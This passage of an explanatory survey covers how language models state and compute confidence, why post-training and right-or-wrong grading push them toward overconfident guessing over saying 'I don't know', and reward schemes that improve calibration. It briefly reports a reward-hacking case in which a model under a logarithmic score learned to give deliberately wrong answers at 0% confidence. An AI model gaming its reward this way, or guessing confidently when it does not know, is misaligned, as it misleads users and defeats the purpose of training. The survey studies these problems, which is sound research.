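| 8 billion | 0.017 | 0.031 | 0.203 | 0.507 | 0.126 |
| 14 billion | 0.030 | 0.024 | 0.202 | 0.504 | 0.154 |

For one-sentence answers, post-training raised the error from about 0.02 or 0.03 to about 0.5. For short phrases, the post-trained models had errors of about 0.95, which would mean they agreed almost completely on answers that were almost all wrong. An error that large suggests a problem with the answer format. Qwen models sometimes wrote out their reasoning when asked for a single word, and the researchers had to discard those replies.

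The table also shows that chain-of-thought broke calibration only for the base models. The post-trained models were much better calibrated with chain-of-thought than when they answered in one sentence.

The errors of base models using chain-of-thought were also less worrying than they look, because these models were underconfident. On the grade-school problems, the most common answer was almost always right but often had only a modest share of the replies. If 30 of 50 attempts end with the correct number and the other 20 contain various mistakes, the confidence is 60%, even though the most common answer is right. Someone who took the most common answer would therefore be right more often than the confidence suggests.

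The researchers compared three versions of Mistral-7B to see which kind of post-training harms calibration: the base model, a version also trained on example answers, and that second version after further training on preferences with direct preference optimization (DPO). The DPO version was significantly miscalibrated, and the other two were better calibrated. This fits the theory, since training on example answers uses the same cross-entropy loss as pretraining and DPO doesn't. The comparison is cleaner than most because all three versions share a base model, but it covers only one small model. Nakkiran and colleagues first attributed the miscalibration to reinforcement learning, but in the ICLR 2026 conference version of the paper they attribute it to "instruction-tuning procedures".

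Another experiment tested the proposed mechanism more directly. The researchers trained small add-ons for five Qwen2.5 base models to predict, from a grade-school problem alone, how the model's own final answers would be distributed. The add-ons did not need to identify the correct answer. Where they predicted the distribution well, the model was also well calibrated. They predicted worst for chain-of-thought and for the smallest model's one-sentence answers. The link between prediction and calibration is a correlation across 15 combinations of model and answer style, so it supports the mechanism but doesn't prove it.

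More accurate base models were no better calibrated than less accurate ones when they answered directly. Kadavath and colleagues had found that calibration improved with size, but they measured the probabilities of lettered options. A small model can score well on the semantic measure by giving widely varied answers to the questions it usually gets wrong.

The theory applies only to questions that resemble the training text, meaning that the reference answers agree with what people usually write. TruthfulQA is designed to break this condition, so Nakkiran and colleagues would not be surprised to find models miscalibrated on it. A model that has learned a popular myth may repeat it in nearly every sample.

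### Calibrated and still wrong

A model is perfectly calibrated at 60% confidence if 60% of the answers it gives with that confidence are right. The other 40% are still wrong, because calibration makes the confidence accurate without making more of the answers correct.

In the extreme case, a model that spreads its probability evenly over all 365 dates is perfectly calibrated and almost always wrong. The error bounds for base models are therefore consistent with good calibration.

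A user who gets a single reply may also fare worse than the semantic confidence suggests, because that figure belongs to the most common answer. Suppose July has a share of 60%, four other months have 10% each, and all five shares match the chance that the month is correct. Someone who always takes the most common answer is right 60% of the time. A single reply at temperature 1 is right only this often:

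0.6 × 0.6 + 4 × (0.1 × 0.1) = **0.40**

The model sometimes writes a less likely month, and that month is usually wrong.

Software can use calibrated confidence to decide which answers to show. If a program showed an answer only when at least 90% of a calibrated model's samples agreed on it, no more than about one in ten of the displayed answers would be wrong. But the program would have to sample many answers to each question, and it would withhold many correct ones. Most users also don't have a calibrated model.

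### Sampling from newer assistants

Commercial services often hide token probabilities, but anyone can ask them the same question repeatedly. In *A Semantic-Sampling Framework for Evaluating Calibration in Open-Ended Question Answering*, Wang, Xiao and colleagues (2026) sampled 50 answers to each question from five commercial models of early 2026. The questions came from SimpleQA, PopQA (about lesser-known people and things) and Humanity's Last Exam (expert-level, in many fields).

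Repeated sampling tends to overestimate the probability of a model's most likely answer. In the birthday example, if a model draws 50 dates at random from 365, the chance that at least two match is 97%. The most common date then makes up at least 4% of the samples, although its true probability is only 0.27%. To avoid this bias, Wang and colleagues picked the most common answer from 25 of the samples and measured its share in the other 25. This method slightly underestimates the top answer's probability when two answers are nearly tied, because the less likely one may be more common in the first 25 samples.

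With this correction, the accuracy and calibration error were:

| Model | SimpleQA accuracy | SimpleQA ECE | PopQA accuracy | PopQA ECE | Last Exam accuracy | Last Exam ECE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 33.6% | 0.18 | 39.9% | 0.26 | 10.1% | 0.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 48.2% | 0.35 | 50.5% | 0.39 | 20.5% | 0.44 |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | 60.9% | 0.17 | 50.8% | 0.31 | 15.1% | 0.52 |
| Grok 4.20 | 22.9% | 0.35 | 40.9% | 0.30 | 6.9% | 0.58 |
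| Mistral Large | 26.0% | 0.51 | 38.9% | 0.47 | 5.3% | 0.67 |

Even the smallest of these errors, 0.17, is several times the typical 0.02 to 0.03 in the table of Qwen3 base models. The correction for sampling bias had lowered these errors by at most 0.02, so that bias wasn't their main cause. Higher accuracy did not guarantee better calibration. On SimpleQA, Claude was more accurate than GPT-5.4 but had about twice the calibration error.

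Before the correction, Claude's average confidence on SimpleQA was 83.5%, and its accuracy was 48.2%. The gap between these averages almost exactly equals the uncorrected expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.3525. They can match only if confidence is too high at practically every level, because underconfident groups would have narrowed the gap without lowering the ECE. The model often repeated the same wrong answer.

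These questions were difficult, and models would presumably do better on ordinary ones. But difficulty alone doesn't explain the overconfidence, because the base models that Nakkiran and colleagues tested were mostly well calibrated on SimpleQA too. The comparison between companies is less reliable, because the PopQA results cover only 499 questions for Claude and about 2,000 for each of the others, and because GPT-5.4 grouped the answers of all five models, including its own.

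*BaseCal* (2026) points out that repeated samples from a post-trained model retain some of its overconfidence, and uses signals from the base model to correct for it. This method requires access to the base model, which users of commercial assistants seldom have.

### Semantic entropy

Semantic confidence considers only the largest group of answers. Semantic entropy also takes account of how the rest are distributed. Farquhar and colleagues introduced it as a way to detect hallucinations in a 2024 paper in *Nature*, building on earlier work by some of the same researchers. Li, Dai and Li (2026), in *Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection*, give the formula as:

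semantic entropy = −sum over groups of *p* × log₂ *p*

Here *p* is a group's share of the samples. In their example, a model answers a question about the capital of Canada with "Toronto", "Montreal", "It's Vancouver" and "The answer is Toronto". The groups have shares of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and the entropy is:

0.5 × 1 + 0.25 × 2 + 0.25 × 2 = **1.5**

If every sample says Ottawa in one wording or another, the entropy is 0. High entropy suggests a hallucination.

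A second model puts two answers in the same group if each implies the other, as "Ottawa" and "It's Ottawa" do. "3 July" implies "in July", but not vice versa, so these two go into separate groups even though they are compatible. The result therefore depends partly on how precise the answers are.

Entropy can distinguish cases that have the same semantic confidence. If two answers have 50% each, the entropy is 1 bit. If one has 50% and five others have 10% each, it is about 2.2 bits, which indicates a wider range of guesses. Researchers usually judge entropy by AUROC instead of calibration because it isn't a probability of being right.

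Li and colleagues tested semantic entropy on three open chat models of about 7 to 8 billion parameters. On three sets of questions, it separated right from wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.66 to 0.78, which is clearly better than chance but far from reliable.

### Errors that repeat in every sample

The main weakness of all these methods is that they can't detect a wrong answer that the model gives every time. If the model answers 3 July in all 50 samples, the semantic confidence is 100% and the entropy is 0, even if the date is wrong.

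*The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) describes Farquhar and colleagues' method, semantic entropy, as addressing the narrower problem of detecting confabulations, meaning arbitrary and incorrect answers. DeepSeek-V3's three different birthdays for Kalai are an example. If a model gives the same false date every time, the error is not arbitrary in this sense, so failing to flag it is a limit of the method's scope.

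Li, Dai and Li sampled ten answers from Llama 3 8B to each question in SQuAD, a set of questions based on Wikipedia. In about 12% of the hallucinations, all ten answers were identical. The share in which all ten had the same meaning could be higher, since differently worded answers can mean the same thing.

They tried to make these errors detectable by fine-tuning the models on several wordings of each correct answer. They reasoned that a model trained to vary its replies would also vary its meaning when it was wrong. Detection improved in most cases. For Qwen2.5 7B on TriviaQA, the AUROC rose from 0.732 to 0.839, but ordinary fine-tuning had already raised it to 0.803, so about two thirds of the gain didn't depend on the varied wordings.

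Wrong answers are especially hard to detect when they are popular misconceptions. *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports that semantic entropy reached an AUROC of only 0.58 on TruthfulQA, while probes on hidden states scored between 0.77 and 0.92. Wrong answers had higher entropy on average than correct ones (0.115 against 0.060), but both values were close to zero. The experiment took only five samples per question, at a temperature of 0.7 and with top-p truncation, which also tends to reduce variation. More varied sampling might help somewhat, though not if the model gives nearly all its probability to the misconception.

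Rewording the question can expose some errors that repeated sampling misses. *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?* (2026) defines a "semantic illusion" as a wrong answer to the original question that becomes right under at least one rewording, without hints. If the model answers every rewording wrongly and never abstains, the paper calls the error a "confabulation". The earlier usage is almost the reverse, since it describes arbitrary errors that tend to change between samples.

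A right answer to one rewording of a question doesn't prove that the model had stored the fact. On a yes/no question, a model that guesses at random has a 94% chance of being right at least once in four rewordings. A change of answer between rewordings also doesn't show which answer is correct.

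## How post-training and grading change a model's confidence

Pretraining penalizes a model for putting too much probability on one answer. Much of post-training has no such penalty, which helps explain why assistants are often overconfident when their base models are not. Developers reward replies that people prefer or that a grader marks as right, and either reward can favour an assertive answer over one that admits doubt.

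### Learning from preferences

Preference training often uses a reward model, a language model that outputs a single score for a reply instead of next-token probabilities. It learns from pairs of replies to the same prompt, where a rater has chosen one of the two:

loss = −ln σ(score of chosen reply − score of rejected reply)

Here σ turns the difference in scores into the probability that a rater would choose the first reply. The assistant then writes new replies, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring replies more likely. The formula contains no term for truth. If raters tend to reject hedged replies, the reward model learns to give those replies low scores and the assistant learns not to hedge.

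*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024) reports average scores of 4.03 for plain statements, 0.82 for statements that stress certainty, and −1.86 for hedged statements. For a plain reply and a hedged reply with these scores, the formula gives a 99.7% chance that a rater would choose the plain one. Human raters showed a similar pattern, rejecting hedges but not favouring words of certainty. This kind of training therefore mainly rewards plain answers such as "3 July".

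Marking down a hedge is reasonable when the answer is right, since the hedge makes it less useful. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, therefore looked at right and wrong answers separately. They argue that a good reward model should score a direct right answer highest, then a hedged right answer, then a hedged wrong answer, and a direct wrong answer lowest. They tested five open reward models by putting "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of some answers. All five usually scored a wrong answer higher without the hedge. When only the right answer had a hedge, the models' accuracy at picking it over a wrong one fell by an average of 22.6%.

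Reward models also give higher scores to replies that state high confidence. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, added a random confidence score of 7 to 10 to one copy of each reply and 0 to 3 to another. The reward models consistently scored the first copy higher, even when raters had rejected the reply. Preference data rarely contains such confidence scores, so the models probably didn't learn this from raters' judgements of them. It may be a side effect of a more general preference for assertive text.

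Leng and colleagues also used six sets of questions to compare versions of Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B before and after preference training. Accuracy generally improved, but stated confidence matched accuracy less closely (a higher ECE) and was worse at separating right answers from wrong ones (a lower AUROC). Kalai and colleagues credit preference training with reducing some falsehoods, such as conspiracy theories and common misconceptions.

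The bias in the reward can be reduced. One method from Leng and colleagues removes the confidence number from a reply before scoring it, and then adjusts the score:

reward = score + 2 × (score − recent average) × (confidence − 0.5)

If a reply scores 1.0 and the recent average is 0.5, stating 90% confidence raises the reward to 1.4, and stating 10% lowers it to 0.6. If the reply scores 0, the same confidence levels give rewards of −0.4 and 0.4. High confidence now raises the reward only for replies that score above average, though a high score doesn't guarantee that a reply is true. Another of their methods retrains the reward model to prefer high confidence on chosen replies and low confidence on rejected ones. On grade-school mathematics, this lowered Llama 3 8B's ECE by 6.44 percentage points and raised its accuracy by 2.73 points compared with ordinary preference training.

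Fein and colleagues instead found the direction in each reward model's hidden states that corresponds to hedging and removed it. The reward models then tended to score hedged answers higher on questions they had got wrong and direct answers higher on questions they had got right. Average accuracy on a general test of reward models stayed at 70.1%. The researchers didn't train assistants with the corrected models, so it is unknown whether those assistants would hedge more appropriately.

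### Learning from right-or-wrong grades

Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks gives a response a reward of 1 if its final answer is right and 0 if it isn't, so the reward doesn't depend on raters' tastes. This training still makes a model more confident, and a small calculation shows why.

Take many questions on which a model gives four candidate answers probabilities of 32%, 26%, 23% and 19%, and suppose that each candidate is right exactly that often. If the model samples its answers, its average reward is:

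0.32² + 0.26² + 0.23² + 0.19² ≈ **0.26**

If the model always gives the top candidate, its average reward is 0.32, so training pushes it towards doing that. Its semantic confidence rises from 32% to 100%, but its most frequent answer is still right only 32% of the time. The cross-entropy loss used in pretraining would have prevented this.

A model can maximize this reward by putting all its probability on one right response or by dividing it among several. *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (Ma, Wen and colleagues, 2026) therefore slightly overstates the case when it argues that any optimal model puts all its probability on a single right response. But the reward doesn't encourage the model to keep a variety of responses, and *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that in practice such training can leave much of the probability on a single output.

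Ma and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B in this way on mathematics problems and tested it on AIME 2024, a 30-problem competition. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98. Its overconfidence rose from 0.312 to 0.362, measured by a version of ECE that counts only the groups in which confidence exceeds accuracy.

The training method they used, called GRPO, also shows what happens to "I don't know". It samples several responses to a question and compares each reward with the average for the group:

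advantage = (reward − group average) ÷ group standard deviation

Training makes responses with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. Suppose a model that doesn't know someone's birth month writes eight responses. Six name a wrong month, one names the right month by luck, and one says "I don't know". The lucky guess has an advantage of 2.65, and the other seven responses, including "I don't know", each have an advantage of −0.38. So training strongly reinforces the guess and discourages "I don't know" as much as it discourages a wrong answer.

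### Why guessing wins under most grading

Kalai and colleagues make the same argument about benchmarks, the public tests that developers use to compare models. Most benchmarks give 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else. If a model has a chance *p* of being right, an answer earns *p* points on average and "I don't know" earns nothing, so guessing scores better whenever *p* is above zero. Even a random birthday has a 1 in 365 chance of earning a point. A model that always guesses will therefore rank above one that has the same knowledge but answers "I don't know" when it is uncertain.

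They propose subtracting a penalty *L* for each error:

expected score = *p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above zero, the score for abstaining, only if *p* is greater than *L* ÷ (1 + *L*). To make answering worthwhile only above a chosen confidence *t*, the penalty must be:

*L* = *t* ÷ (1 − *t*)

For *t* = 0.75, the penalty is 0.75 ÷ 0.25 = **3**. (The 2025 preprint misprints this as 2, while the version published in *Nature* in 2026 has 3.) The expected scores are then:

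| Chance of being right | Answer, no penalty | Answer, penalty of 3 | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.60 | −0.60 | 0 |
| 75% | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 90% | 0.90 | 0.60 | 0 |

Penalties for wrong answers aren't new, and the American SAT once had them. Kalai and colleagues add that the question itself should state the penalty, an approach they call an open rubric. Without this, a model that often abstains and one that usually guesses could each be right for some purpose, and scores couldn't be used to decide which is better. When the penalty is stated, a good model should guess if it is zero and abstain more often as it rises. They call this behavioural calibration, and it doesn't require the model to state its confidence as a percentage.

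Kalai and colleagues examined ten benchmarks from well-known leaderboards, including GPQA (difficult science questions), SWE-bench (software repairs) and Humanity's Last Exam. Nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The exception was WildBench, where a language model grades replies to real user requests from 1 to 10. Even there, "I don't know" might get 3 or 4 because it doesn't help the user, while a fair reply with some factual errors could get 5 or 6.

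### The SimpleQA comparison

OpenAI's results on SimpleQA illustrate the effect with two small reasoning models from 2025. Kalai and colleagues compared the older o4-mini with gpt-5-thinking-mini. The last three columns apply different penalties to their figures:

| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained | Points per 100 questions, no penalty | Penalty of 1 | Penalty of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
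| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% | 24 | −51 | −201 |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% | 22 | −4 | −56 |

o4-mini is slightly more accurate than the newer model, but it made nearly three times as many errors. A penalty of only 0.05 points per error would put the newer model ahead. With a penalty of 1 point per error, the newer model would have scored higher by abstaining on every question, so it still answered too often for that penalty, but nobody had told it about one.

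Kalai and colleagues later repeated the comparison. GPT-5-mini got 16.0% right and abstained on 63.2% of questions, while o4-mini got 20.6% right and abstained on 2.6%. The researchers then told both models that only right answers would earn credit and to guess if unsure. GPT-5-mini abstained on 1.5% and got 21.8% right, slightly more than o4-mini's 20.2%. Its lower accuracy in the first test had come from abstaining rather than from knowing less. The abstentions had also been well chosen, since giving them up added about 6 right answers and 56 wrong ones per 100 questions.

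In another test, they checked whether the choice of grading would discourage a developer from adopting a simple safeguard. The model answers twice, compares its two answers, and abstains if they are inconsistent. They tried this on four leading models of early 2026 with all 4,326 SimpleQA questions:

| Model | Accuracy, usual grading | With safeguard | Score with a stated penalty of 1 | With safeguard |
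|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 0.71 | 0.61 | 0.46 | 0.55 |
| GPT-5 | 0.49 | 0.42 | 0.18 | 0.30 |
| Grok 4 | 0.49 | 0.36 | 0.22 | 0.26 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 0.37 | 0.34 | 0.14 | 0.17 |

The safeguard reduced errors in all four models but lowered their scores under the usual grading. When the penalty for wrong answers was stated, the safeguard raised their scores instead. The models abstained more when the stated penalty was higher, but not enough. At penalties of 3 and 9, all four scored below zero without the safeguard, so they would have done better by never answering.

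### Objections to the grading argument

Penalties for wrong answers could make models abstain too often. Confidence signals are imperfect, and in the simulation by Yona and colleagues, cutting errors to 5% meant withholding half of the correct answers. A user who wants a starting point for a search may prefer a guess. But models also lose points under a penalty score when they are too cautious. With a penalty of 1, a model that abstains despite an 80% chance of being right gives up an average of 0.6 points each time. Testing at several penalties, including zero, would reveal whether a model abstains regardless of the penalty.

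The penalty is harder to choose for ordinary use, because people rarely tell a chatbot how serious a mistake would be. Kalai and colleagues concede that tests without a stated penalty are more realistic for this reason. A wrong guess at an acronym does little harm, while a wrong capacity limit for a lift could be dangerous. A model that follows stated penalties perfectly might still judge unstated ones badly. Grading every reply as right, wrong or an abstention also leaves out useful replies in between, such as "sometime in autumn".

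Public benchmarks may also have little influence on training. Kalai and colleagues say that developers in effect choose data, architectures and algorithms to raise benchmark scores. They point out that companies such as Google and OpenAI report results on many of the same benchmarks. This shows that the scores matter for publicity, but not how much they affect training. The SimpleQA comparison is evidence against a strong version of their claim, because OpenAI released a model that abstained far more than its predecessor even though it scored lower on accuracy. OpenAI's published rules for its models also ranked giving no answer above giving a wrong one.

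The argument doesn't depend entirely on public benchmarks. A developer who ignored every leaderboard but rewarded only right answers during reinforcement learning would create the same incentive to guess, and more directly. Web search makes more questions answerable but doesn't remove the incentive, because when a search finds nothing, guessing still scores at least as well as abstaining. The grading argument is a strong account of which behaviour a right-or-wrong score rewards, but no one has measured how much of a particular assistant's overconfidence comes from benchmarks, training rewards or raters' dislike of hedges.

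### Rewarding calibrated confidence

If the reward causes the problem, a different reward might fix it. In *Beyond Binary Rewards* (2025), Damani and colleagues have the model write an answer and a confidence *c*, and subtract a Brier score from the usual reward:

reward = *y* − (*c* − *y*)²

As before, *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the answer has a chance *p* of being right, the average reward works out as:

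*p*² − (*c* − *p*)²

The second term is zero only when the stated confidence equals the true chance of being right, and the first term grows with that chance. The model therefore gets the highest average score by giving the answer most likely to be right and stating its true chance of being right. If that chance is 60%, stating 60% scores 0.36 on average, while stating 100% scores 0.20.

The Brier score is a proper scoring rule, which means that stating the true probability gets the best average score, but not every proper scoring rule works in this role. Damani and colleagues also tried a logarithmic score on a toy task with a correct-answer rate of about one in three. The model learned to give an answer that was certain to be wrong and state 0% confidence in it, which made its calibration perfect and its accuracy zero. This was the best strategy under the logarithmic score, because at those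 odds a real attempt with accurate confidence earns about −0.30 on average and a deliberate error earns 0. With the Brier score, the model kept trying and reached an accuracy of 34.4% with an ECE of 0.02. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (2026) describes a range of such rewards, some of which favour overconfidence or underconfidence and tend to produce it in experiments.

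Damani and colleagues report that RLCR substantially improved calibration on both familiar and unfamiliar kinds of question, with no loss of accuracy. Ma and colleagues did find a loss, which they attribute to a conflict between accuracy and calibration during training. If a model's more confident responses are also more often right, training it towards right responses raises its confidence, while an overconfident model needs to become less confident. This is compatible with the formula above, which describes the best final result rather than the training process.

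Their alternative, DCPO, gives the reasoning and answer one reward for being right, and the confidence a separate reward for matching a mixture of whether the answer was right and the share of right answers among several attempts at the same question. On five sets of mathematics problems, it reduced the ECE of Qwen3-8B from 0.435 to 0.128. Its accuracy matched that of ordinary reinforcement learning and was 4.3% higher than RLCR's. However, *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* later compared the methods on mathematics, also with Qwen3-8B, and found RLCR slightly more accurate than both DCPO and ordinary reinforcement learning. RLCR's loss of accuracy therefore seems to depend on the training setup.

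### Confidence that stays at a few high values

That later comparison, from September 2026, also identifies an obstacle for all these rewards. Reinforcement learning can only reward what the model writes. Before this training, Qwen3-8B and two other open reasoning models stated a confidence below 50% in fewer than 5% of their responses, even though many of their answers were wrong. A model that almost never writes "30%" is almost never rewarded for writing it at the right time. The paper proves that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model writes that value less often.

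RLCR mostly moved probability among a few high confidence scores. From an easier to a harder set of math problems, the trained model's accuracy fell by 39.1%, but its average confidence fell by only 9.7%.

The proposed remedy, CalibSFT, is a round of training on examples before reinforcement learning starts. The model first answers each question 50 times. The target confidence for each response is the average of the share of the 50 answers that were right and that response's own score (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 30 of the 50 were right, the right responses get a target of 80% and the wrong ones 30%. Across all 50 responses, the targets average 60%, which is the model's success rate on the question. The developers then select equal numbers of examples for each target value, so that the model practises low confidence as often as high. The model learns confidence from all the selected examples,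 but it learns reasoning and answers only from the correct ones, to avoid teaching it wrong solutions.

The results below are averages over eight sets of mathematics problems, which resemble the training data, and eight sets of other questions, such as trivia and reading comprehension, which don't. In each cell, the mathematics result comes first:

| Training of Qwen3-8B | Accuracy | ECE | Brier score | AUROC |
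|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the released model | 59.3% / 45.4% | 0.344 / 0.469 | 0.332 / 0.452 | 0.719 / 0.657 |
| Reward for right answers only | 64.2% / 43.9% | 0.315 / 0.515 | 0.311 / 0.503 | 0.732 / 0.642 |
| CalibSFT only | 58.5% / 46.4% | 0.142 / 0.255 | 0.173 / 0.292 | 0.799 / 0.612 |
| RLCR only | 65.3% / 44.0% | 0.145 / 0.312 | 0.144 / 0.311 | 0.824 / 0.694 |
| CalibSFT, then RLCR | 67.2% / 45.7% | 0.086 / 0.182 | 0.128 / 0.232 | 0.863 / 0.713 |

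Rewarding only right answers slightly improved calibration on mathematics, where accuracy rose, and worsened it on the other questions, where accuracy fell. The changes in accuracy partly explain the changes in calibration, because if a model's confidence stays near the maximum, its expected calibration error (ECE) falls whenever it gets more answers right. Ma and colleagues used their separate measure of overconfidence for this reason.

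Combining CalibSFT with RLCR gave the best confidence on both kinds of question, but the benefits only partly carried over to unfamiliar questions, where ECE was still 0.182, about twice that on mathematics. CalibSFT alone made confidence on the unfamiliar questions better calibrated but worse at separating right from wrong answers (AUROC fell from 0.657 to 0.612). With Gemma4-E2B, a smaller model from Google, adding CalibSFT to RLCR reduced the average ECE on six sets of questions from 0.234 to 0.125.

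*Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also reports that confidence written as a number collapses to a handful of values, and proposes calculating the confidence instead of sampling it as text. Training can adjust this calculation directly, without waiting for the model to write a rare number and get a reward for it.

### A failed attempt and a later fix

Examples of low confidence were just as important in a smaller experiment without reinforcement learning. In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) aimed to teach Gemma 3 4B to state in one reply how reliable it would appear from ten sampled answers. Cacioli registered the method and success criteria in advance, which prevents a researcher from changing them to suit the results.

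At the start, the model gave near-maximum confidence to 97.7% of its answers to trivia questions, although only 57.2% were right. Its stated confidence had an AUROC of 0.554, barely better than chance. Cacioli sampled ten answers to each of 2,000 training questions and set each question's target confidence by how many were right, from 5% for none to 95% for all ten. Cacioli calls this self-consistency, but the method requires an answer key because the targets depend on how many answers were right rather than how many matched each other.

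The registered plan kept only questions where the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on errors. This removed 893 questions, including nearly all those with a low target. The model learned to write "95%" almost every time. AUROC fell to 0.509 and accuracy to 49.6%. The experiment failed by its registered criteria.

Cacioli then put the removed questions back and repeated the training. AUROC on new trivia questions rose to 0.774. A control model, trained with the same targets shuffled among the questions, stayed at 0.501, so the improvement came from the link between questions and targets rather than from practice with the format. But the trained model now gave almost no confidence levels except 5% and 95%. It was right on 77.1% of the answers it gave with 95% confidence and 22.3% of those it gave with 5%. These figures imply an ECE of about 0.18 and a Brier score of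 about 0.21. Before training, average confidence had exceeded accuracy by roughly 40 percentage points.

The fix did not restore accuracy, which was 49.7%. Training on wrong answers probably did not cause the drop, because accuracy had fallen just as far when the filter excluded them. On multiple-choice questions from MMLU, which were absent from the training data, AUROC rose only from 0.535 to 0.616. MMLU accuracy rose from 54.2% to 77.4%, but the model had also changed how it wrote its answers, so the two accuracy figures are hard to compare. Cacioli treats the whole result as exploratory because the successful version was not part of the registered plan.

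## How a model produces a statement of its own confidence

When a model answers "3 July" and adds that it is 90% sure, it generates the "90%" token by token, just like the date. The number could just be a common way to end such a reply, or it could depend on something the model has computed about this particular answer. The text looks the same in both cases, but researchers can change the hidden states in open models and see whether the number changes.

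### Where the number comes from

Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues (2026), in *How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?*, did this with Gemma 3 27B, an open chat model from Google with 27 billion parameters. They collected its answers to trivia questions, then gave it each question again, followed by its answer, a line break and a request to rate the answer on a ten-step scale from "No chance" to "Almost certain". The prompt ended with "Confidence:", so the next token was the start of the rating.

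Since attention uses only the current and earlier positions, the hidden state at the line break can't depend on the later request for a rating. If the model assesses its answer only when asked, the line break should have no special effect on the rating. The researchers tested this in five ways.

Steering adds a chosen vector to a hidden state. The researchers took 25 correct answers that the model had rated "Almost certain" and 25 correct answers it had rated "No chance", averaged the hidden states at the line break for each group, and subtracted one average from the other. Adding this vector at the line break raised the ratings of other answers, and subtracting it lowered them. The effect was strongest in layers 21 to 25 of 62. Steering at the final colon worked best in layers 30 to 35. Steering at the token right after the line break had no effect.

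In the patching experiment, the researchers replaced the embeddings of the answer's tokens with averages from other answers, so that the model could no longer assess the answer. Its confidence fell to the lowest step. They then restored the original hidden state at one position in one layer. Restoring it at the line break in layer 25 recovered about 24% of the lost confidence, while restoring it at the next token recovered none. A full recovery was unlikely because the rest of the network was still processing the damaged answer.

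Replacing the hidden state at the line break with an average over many answers partly disrupted the model's confidence ratings. This suggests that the model normally uses the information in that state to produce its ratings.

The researchers tested whether the model's hidden state at the line break holds information about confidence or just the content of the answer. They copied that state from a question with a low confidence rating into one with a high rating. The rating fell, although the text of the question and answer stayed the same. The opposite swap raised the rating. Swaps between answers with similar ratings didn't produce these shifts, so the copied state carried information about confidence.

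The last method, attention blocking, stops one position from reading another. For this the researchers used a shorter prompt that asked for a digit from 0 to 9:

| Blocked connection | Ratings that changed | Layers with the largest effect |
|---|---|---|
| Line break reading the answer | About 20% | 22–28 |
| Final colon reading the line break | About 21% | 30–36 |
| Final colon reading the question and answer | About 10%, the same as a control | None |

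The order of the layers suggests that the model assesses the answer as soon as it is complete, stores the result at the line break, and retrieves it when it has to write a rating. However, each block left most ratings unchanged. In the longer prompt, blocking the direct connection from the line break to the colon had no effect, perhaps because the hundred or more tokens between them passed the information on. Kumaran and colleagues regard this storage and retrieval as the main way the model produces a rating, but not the only one.

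They found a similar role for the line break in Qwen 2.5 7B and in Magistral Small, a reasoning model with 24 billion parameters. But erasing the hidden state at the line break made no difference in Magistral, because information about confidence had also built up in the written reasoning. The wording of that reasoning may matter too. *Uncovering Superficial Cues That Affect Confidence in LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that suppressing certain phrases while a model reasons changes its confidence.

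### More than token probabilities, but no more accurate

The stored assessment seems to be more than a copy of the answer's token probabilities. Kumaran and colleagues tried to predict Gemma's ratings from six summaries of those probabilities, including the average and the lowest. The six summaries together explained 10% of the variance in the ratings, and adding the hidden state at the line break explained another 38%. Steering the position from which the model generates the first token of its answer had no effect on the rating, which also suggests that the rating comes from a separate computation.

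The researchers call this computation a "sophisticated" self-evaluation, but the 38% refers to variation in the stated confidence, not in accuracy. Although the ratings drew on extra information, they separated right from wrong answers less well (AUROC 0.71) than the average log-probability of the answer's tokens did (0.75).

In a follow-up, *How LLMs Detect and Correct Their Own Errors* (2026), Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues showed Gemma its own answers and asked whether they were correct. It accepted 98% of its right answers, but also 68% of its wrong ones. Token probabilities predicted which wrong answers it would reject no better than chance (AUROC 0.48), while stated confidence predicted this better (0.74). The model can therefore detect some errors that it rated as probable when writing them, though it misses most errors.

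The researchers then asked for a second answer, and accuracy rose from 75.5% to 79.2%. When Gemma replaced a wrong answer, its stated confidence in the original hardly predicted whether the replacement would be right (0.52). A probe on the hidden state at the line break did somewhat better (0.61). The hidden state thus contains a little information about whether the model can correct itself, and this information is missing from its stated confidence.

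### Components that raise confidence in wrong answers

Zhao, He and colleagues (2026), in *Wired for Overconfidence*, looked for the parts of a model that make it state high confidence in a wrong answer. They used two chat models, Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B, each with about 3 billion parameters. Each model answered a question and then rated its confidence in the answer from 0 to 99.

For each wrong answer, the researchers made a second prompt that was identical except that it contained the right answer instead. They selected the cases where the model was much more confident in its own wrong answer than in the right one. They measured confidence as the average logit of high ratings, such as 70 and 90, minus the average logit of low ratings, such as 10 and 30.

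They then estimated how much each connection between the model's attention heads and feed-forward parts contributed to this difference. Qwen has more than 500,000 such connections. Removing the 3,000 most important ones reduced the confidence signal by 74% to 79%, depending on the model and the questions. For Qwen on PopQA, it fell from 10.05 to 2.13. The important components were mainly in the middle and late layers and were much the same across question sets. Eight of Qwen's ten most important components on PopQA were also in the top ten on both NQOpen (questions from Google searches) and MMLU.

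A further test asked what these components respond to. Qwen had wrongly answered that Henry Feilden was an architect. The researchers replaced "architect" with four other answers, and did the same for the other selected PopQA questions:

| Replacement | Example | Average fall in the confidence signal |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer | "politician" | 8.50 |
| Right answer in other words | "political leader" | 8.24 |
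| Plausible wrong answer | "priest" | 7.71 |
| Unrelated answer of similar length | "board game" | 8.68 |

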